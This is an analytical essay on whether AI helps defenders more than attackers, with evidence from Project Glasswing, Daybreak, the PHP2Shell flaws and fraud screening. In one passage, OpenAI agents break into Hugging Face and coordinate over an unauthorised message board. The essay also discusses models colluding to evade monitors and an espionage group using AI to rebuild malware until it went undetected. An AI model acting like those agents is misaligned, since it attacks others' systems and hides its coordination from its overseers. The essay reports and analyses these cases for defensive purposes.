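He writes that the most compelling criticism of defensive acceleration is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. If liability laws were not enough, he would support giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Such a pause would give defenders more time, as the head start does in the patching race, but it would be far more disruptive.

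### Byrnes's objections

Steve Byrnes (2022) doubts, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, that good AGIs could reliably protect everyone from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them do what is needed. Responsible people would also hesitate to use an AGI aggressively. Byrnes thinks people are more likely to turn to extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI or creating friendly AGIs that no longer accept correction, though he considers this unlikely too. He writes about systems that have escaped human control, but most of his reasons would also apply to a criminal or a government with a very powerful system.

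The usual argument that attack is easier than defence is that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to block them all. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) formalises this as an "OR-of-ANDs": a break-in happens if any one path succeeds, and a path succeeds only if every step along it does. The second condition helps the defender, who can stop an attack at any step.

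The speed of each side then matters a great deal. If an intruder has to get past ten defences in turn, with an even chance at each one that the defender will notice first, about one attack in 1,024 succeeds. A thousand independent attacks would have roughly a 62% chance of at least one break-in. If the defender became twice as fast, and so noticed first two times out of three, that chance would fall to about 2%. If the attacker became twice as fast instead, a break-in would be almost certain. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches the same general conclusion, that a small change in relative speed can offset a very large change in the number of attacks.

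According to the paper, it is hard to say whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more, but defenders can slow things down on purpose, for example by requiring a person's approval before a risky action or by limiting how fast data can leave a network. Attackers often have to work slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

There is also evidence that attackers' advantage has been overstated. A policy brief from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes most of the apparent advantage to attackers' fairly simple goals and defenders' poor management. It finds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and was relatively ineffective. AI could help with poor management, although Murphy and Stone's evidence suggests that many managers will be slow to ask for its help.

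Buterin goes further, predicting that cybersecurity will eventually favour defence strongly. He expects developers to have AI agents look for flaws before releasing a program, and in some cases to prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. He thinks errors will remain where people struggle to specify what they want, and in software that matters too little for anyone to check carefully. He argues that neither exception should apply to the systems that keep people alive. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts. An old water utility may also take many years to reach this level of security.

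Defenders have to obey laws that criminals can ignore. An attacker can take over thousands of strangers' computers and use them in the next attack, but in many countries a defender who broke into the same computers to repair them would be committing a crime. Even on their own systems, defenders should test a repair before installing it everywhere, which takes time. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

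But obeying the law has advantages too. Defenders can buy computing power openly, hire staff, share information with one another and ask a court to seize an attacker's servers. A government could also authorise some repairs on other people's machines in an emergency. The public would have to trust the government not to use that permission for spying.

Byrnes's objections matter most where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, as with an engineered epidemic, because a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough there.

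### Whether defenders can trust their own systems

An AI agent that protects a network needs many of the permissions that an intruder would want. It has to read the logs and the source code, and it may have to shut down machines or change passwords. If the agent pursues some other goal, it could use those permissions to attack the network.

OpenAI's agents showed this kind of misalignment when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The same skills could have helped protect Hugging Face if the agents had kept to their assigned work.

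Better hacking ability alone would therefore not make AI systems good defenders. The argument for defensive AI depends on progress in alignment, even though better alignment also makes AI more useful to people who want to misuse it.

Drexler's proposal would let defenders use models that are less well aligned. An organisation would have several models propose competing plans and criticise each other's, rather than rely on one powerful agent. People would choose among the plans, specialised agents would carry out one step at a time, and other systems would monitor those agents. A dishonest model would have to fool its critics or get them to collude with it. Drexler thinks such collusion is hard when there are many systems, they differ in training and purpose, and they can communicate only through limited channels.

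The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily those conditions can fail. The agents came from a single developer, and they found a way to exchange messages through a channel their owner had not planned. Anyone who builds a defence on Drexler's principles has to enforce the limits on communication against systems that may be very good at getting round them.

Brockman recommends a more modest start for organisations that are new to this. They should give an agent read-only access to a few records, have a person make every decision, and let the agent act by itself only on narrowly defined tasks, once they have gained confidence in it. This limits the damage a misaligned agent could do, but it also slows the response to an attack, since the person who has to approve each step may be asleep when the attack begins.

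Nouri adds that attackers will try to tamper with the defensive models. If a model has learned what normal activity looks like, an attacker can shift that baseline, for example by making small suspicious transfers every day for months before a large one.

### Who restrains the owners

Even if defensive agents are perfectly aligned with the company or government that owns them, someone has to make sure that the owner does not misuse them. A company whose agents guarded a thousand water utilities could read the utilities' records or threaten to cut off their protection. An interior ministry could use a system that detects unusual behaviour to find people who had started attending protests. Friederich's worry about the power of whoever controls an aligned AGI also applies to defensive systems, and fewer people could resist the owner of a stronger system.

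LeCun's prediction that bad people would not have superior technology assumes that the owners of the best systems will not be the bad people. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast, though, that concentrated power worried him more than anything else about AI. His remedy is open-source AI that anyone can adapt. Buterin also wants AI capabilities to spread, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one party gets far ahead of all the others.

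This remedy conflicts with Brockman's plan. If companies publish their best models, no single owner can dominate, but attackers get the models on the same day as defenders, who lose their head start. If companies restrict the models to trusted defenders, the head start lasts longer, but the companies also keep their power over everyone who depends on them for longer. OpenAI's letter states that "no single company should control the future", yet under trusted access a few companies decide who may use the strongest tools. Companies could compromise by restricting each new model for a few months and then sharing it more widely, which would work better for defending software than for defending against pathogens.

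Outside inspection could restrain owners without helping attackers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company's systems. Six days is a short time to understand a single incident. Inspectors checking whether a company was misusing its defensive agents would need regular access, and a legal right to it in case the company refused.

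Some defences require less trust in their owners than others. Buterin prefers technology that would "armor the sheep" to technology for hunting wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. A school's air filters give their manufacturer no control over the pupils. Software repairs require almost as little trust. A water utility can have its own experts, or another company's AI, examine a repair before installing it, though they might miss a weakness hidden on purpose. The repair will also keep working if the company that wrote it later becomes hostile. The utility has much less protection against the owner of an agent that constantly watches its network and has permission to stop the pumps.

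## What defensive use of AI has achieved so far

AI has made it much quicker to find flaws in software, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. Even then, the fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. A company can therefore report thousands of discoveries without anyone knowing how much harm they prevented.

### Project Glasswing

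Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity.

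Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flags a suspected flaw and estimates its severity. Anthropic or an outside security firm then tries to reproduce the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a detailed report for the program's maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, design the fix.

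By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real. Of the real flaws, 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated, and it had overrated the other three in ten or so.

Far fewer flaws had been repaired. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs and were already flooded with poor AI-generated reports.

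The 14% figure is early, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced repairs. But it accepts that the figure is low partly because there are too few people to do the work.

Companies that repaired their own code fixed flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies owning the code, which meant they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to act. It doesn't say how serious the flaws were.

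In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already defended its secrecy by pointing out that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for delay, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. They can look up the 65 repairs that had public advisories by 22 May and Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox, but not the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own products.

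### Daybreak and the Defense Factory

OpenAI's equivalent for open-source software is Patch the Planet, part of its Daybreak programme. It tries to save maintainers some work by giving them a tested repair with the report. Experts from the security firm Trail of Bits review what the models find, and the maintainers decide whether to accept each repair. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 repairs produced and 458 accepted.

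| Work | Flaws counted | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's open-source search, to 22 May 2026 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Patch the Planet | 1,885 issues of any severity, some not yet confirmed | 458 accepted by maintainers | 24% |

The two companies' shares aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only serious flaws that it had already reported, six weeks into its project, while OpenAI's total includes issues that people still had to check. Maintainers had accepted 69% of OpenAI's repairs, which is a better sign for its approach. An accepted repair still has to go into a new version of the program, which users then have to install.

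OpenAI faced the same problem internally. It assigned more than 250 people to search over 100 service areas for flaws, and turned the effort into what it calls a Defense Factory. AI agents list the company's systems, search them, test each suspected flaw in a disposable copy of the software, find the team responsible, and write a fix for people to review. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

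OpenAI found that 37% of the agents' raw findings were duplicates, and that agents could reproduce only 19.5% in a running system. The rest were not all false alarms, because a test can fail when the copy of the software lacks something it needs. After this testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI had to withdraw only 0.53% of its repairs, which is encouraging because people often put off updates for fear of breaking something.

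Later checks found that some repairs had gone into the code but had not reached all the machines running it. OpenAI had this trouble on its own computers despite its resources, so a hospital with one technician will probably have more. OpenAI does not give the total number of flaws found or repaired, so its percentages show how well the process works but not how much safer the company has become.

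After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access to its models and technical help. Their staff used these to check code, write fixes and confirm that the fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI does not report how many flaws they fixed or whether attackers had tried to exploit any of them.

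### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A better test is a case in which attackers and defenders knew about the same flaws. PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

People had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains why PHP's developers left it unrepaired. Each possible fix might break existing programs or create a new weakness, and the security team could not agree on one. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy with other work.

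In 2026 the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for work on the language, enrolled PHP in Patch the Planet, and the security firm Calif began an audit. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting with Dusch, an engineer working on security for the foundation, because it had a small working attack. So AI's main contribution on the older flaw was helping to prove that it was dangerous. The developers might have kept arguing about the danger if the model had been able to describe flaws but had refused to test them.

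The audit reported the problems in August, and the fixes came out on 21 October. The delay is probably partly due to the team's size. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who don't judge a report until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

The developers had planned to keep details of the flaws secret until 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but others learned of them earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers (honeypots) to attract attackers and record what they do. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon reported that someone had tried to use the flaws against a decoy on 17 October. Amazon also found several attack programs on 21 October, the earliest from about 02:00 UTC, 12 hours before the repairs came out. It could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaws.

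Chainguard also released the repairs to its own customers before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks the reports do not hold up and that releasing early was the wrong decision. Early release protects the customers who get the repairs, but it also lets attackers study the repairs while everyone else is still waiting.

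Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October while they installed the repairs. The hosting company DreamHost repaired its whole network by the next day, which protected all its customers' sites. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the repair, and how to tell whether it had worked.

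By the morning of 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation.

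That changed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream uncovered. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, and narrowed it to 240 targets. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw. On 22 of them, they only left themselves a way back in. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers left signs of having used AI, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

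Dream based its account on logs and tools it recovered from the attackers, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on it. If Dream is right, the breaches happened two or three days after the patches came out, when most observers had still seen only attacks on decoys. The lack of confirmed breaches in the first week was therefore weak evidence that there had been none.

Even so, the mass break-in that many people feared had not happened by the end of October. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted it. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Luck also played a part. Tsai passes on an explanation that the attack works well against a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy server, because other visitors' requests interfere. Many sites that had not installed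 the fixes may have been safe for that reason.

This protection may not last. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits has built an attack that works against standard servers under load, and has kept it private. Devices that no longer receive updates will remain exposed for as long as people use them. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers repaired seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because the first repair for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

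*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, as far as it knew, "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". The dates fit, since the alarm came in August and the first known attempt in October. But the lead of about two months was too short, because someone attacked a decoy four days before the repairs were ready. In a simple model of the race to patch a flaw, attackers find it through their own searching. In this case the attacker may have learned of it through a leak from the defenders' side, and faster searching would not have helped against that.

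Whether the audit did more good than harm depends on how soon attackers would otherwise have learned to exploit the flaws. If that would have taken another ten years, the audit brought the danger forward and harmed the owners of the 24 firewalls. But the audit may have prevented something far worse if criminals with open-weight models would have exploited the flaws within a few months, with no repair on the way. The second case seems more likely, given how quickly those models are improving, but one audit is not enough to settle the question.

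### A spy group that rebuilt its tools

The PHP repair works against every attack on those two flaws, whoever wrote the attack. Much everyday security depends instead on recognising the attackers' tools. A security company finds a piece of malware, works out how to recognise it, and sends that information to its customers' computers, which then block the malware. Part of the defence is that the attackers then have to spend time and money building something new.

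In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes how a Russian espionage group used Claude to reduce the work of evading detection. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested it until none did. The group then used the new version. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

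The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July, so some of the evidence for the campaign comes from outside Anthropic.

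A simple calculation shows why rebuilding speed matters. Suppose security companies take *D* days to detect each new version of a tool and block it everywhere, and the attackers then need *R* days to build the next one. The attackers have a working tool for this share of the time:

D / (D + R)

In an invented example, defenders take two days to detect each new version and attackers take 14 days to rebuild, so the attackers can operate 12.5% of the time. If AI cuts rebuilding to six hours, that share rises to 89%. If defenders also use AI and cut detection to six hours, it falls to 50%, still four times the share before either side had AI. To get back to 12.5%, defenders would have to block each new version within about an hour.

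Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now evade traditional detection faster than defenders can respond. The qualification is sensible because Anthropic does not report how long the rebuilt tools went undetected or how many victims the group would have reached without AI. The report is good evidence that the group automated the rebuilding, but weaker evidence of how much it gained by doing so.

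The problem is also limited, because attackers can disguise a program more easily than what they do with it. However often the group rebuilt its malware, it still had to sign in to other people's accounts and copy whole mailboxes, which defenders can watch for. Anthropic eventually disrupted the operation by monitoring its own service, but by then the group had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, which banning accounts could not recover.

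### Fraud and influence operations

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support the transfer request. This is one of the few cases in the companies' publications that put a definite sum on the harm prevented, but it is a single case, and Anthropic does not say whether the bank's ordinary checks would have caught the fraud.

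Older forms of AI have a longer record of defensive use. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover about $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in the financial year that ended in September 2024. These systems are defensive AI too, although they look for unusual payments and have little in common with a chatbot.

Sums like these can rise even as losses grow. Suppose criminals attempt $100 million of fraud and a bank stops 80% of it, so customers lose $20 million. If AI helps criminals attempt $200 million the next year and better software stops 85%, the bank can truthfully say it prevented $170 million of fraud, up from $80 million, but its customers lose $30 million, 50% more than the year before. Judging whether defence has kept pace therefore requires figures for losses as well as for fraud prevented.

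New kinds of attack also make the record harder to assess. Scribner notes that in October banks were detecting unauthorised third-party agents inside customers' accounts and rushing to contain the problem. These detections are good news, but they don't show how many agents the banks missed.

Evidence of harm avoided is weakest for influence operations, in which governments or other groups secretly try to change public opinion. Anthropic's September report lists them among the seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted, and names state propaganda institutions among those responsible. Banning an account stops it from producing more material with that company's models, but the ban is not evidence that anyone would have believed the material.

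Many such operations may have had little effect to begin with. When OpenAI described several banned operations in June 2025, its lead investigator said that AI had not generally won them more engagement. If so, shutting them down prevented little harm at the time, though it may have stopped a few from improving. LeCun's proposed defence, a personal assistant that filters propaganda for each voter, would act much closer to the point of harm. To show that it worked, researchers would have to compare users' beliefs with those of similar people who did not use one.

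### Biology

Screening of DNA orders has produced the result most like a software repair. After Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues found a weakness in the screening programs, the makers improved them, and the new versions caught an average of about 97% of the AI-redesigned toxins that were most likely to work. Nobody made the toxins, so this tested only the software. It is still a clear success, because companies reduced the weakness before anyone is known to have used it.

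The remaining 3% matters more here than it would in a spam filter. A customer who ordered ten independent designs, each with a 3% chance of escaping notice, would get at least one past the software about 26% of the time, unless the supplier investigated after the first suspicious order.

AI has also helped researchers design treatments. In January 2025, a team led by scientists at the University of Washington and the Technical University of Denmark reported in *Nature* that proteins designed with AI had protected mice from lethal doses of snake-venom toxins. Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues used a group of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. Two of them bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

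These results weaken the worry that AI will help only the people who design toxins, but they come from laboratories. A protein that protects a mouse may fail in people, and one that passes every trial still has to be manufactured and delivered. AI can shorten the design stage from months to days without much shortening trials, manufacturing or delivery. The slowest stage then soon determines how long the whole process takes, as it does when a software patch takes a month to install.

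Nobody can tell how many epidemics these defences have prevented, if any. No attacker is known to have released a pathogen designed with AI, but that could be because safeguards and screening work, because making a pathogen is still too hard, or because very few people have tried.

### Where defence has kept pace

Defenders have done best where an organisation could search its own software, write the repair and install it without asking anyone else. Mozilla and OpenAI could do most of this themselves, and DreamHost could protect all its customers' sites at once. The models that found flaws for volunteer maintainers were just as good, but in the first weeks of Glasswing only one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic reported had been repaired. Volunteer projects had fewer people to check and repair flaws, which explains most of the difference.

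Some kinds of defence also last longer than others. Repairing a flaw removes it permanently, so each repair leaves attackers with less to find. A description of malware stops being useful as soon as attackers rebuild the program, which AI has made easy. Fraud detection falls somewhere in between. Criminals can change their story to get past a filter, but they still have to move money into an account, and that step is harder to automate than rewriting an email.

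In biology, defenders have kept up in the few tests where the work resembles software development, such as updating a screening program. They have not yet shown that they could develop and deliver a treatment quickly enough in a real outbreak. Better AI would help them most if it also shortened clinical trials and manufacturing.

Fixing more software flaws would now add more protection than finding more of them. In May, Anthropic already had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had yet to report. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security, and Anthropic is helping to fund work on sorting the reports that maintainers receive. Credits pay for more AI, which can write and test repairs. The PHP developers had known about one of their flaws for two years but lacked time, agreement and a convincing reason to act. AI gave them that reason, but people still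 had to agree on the repair.
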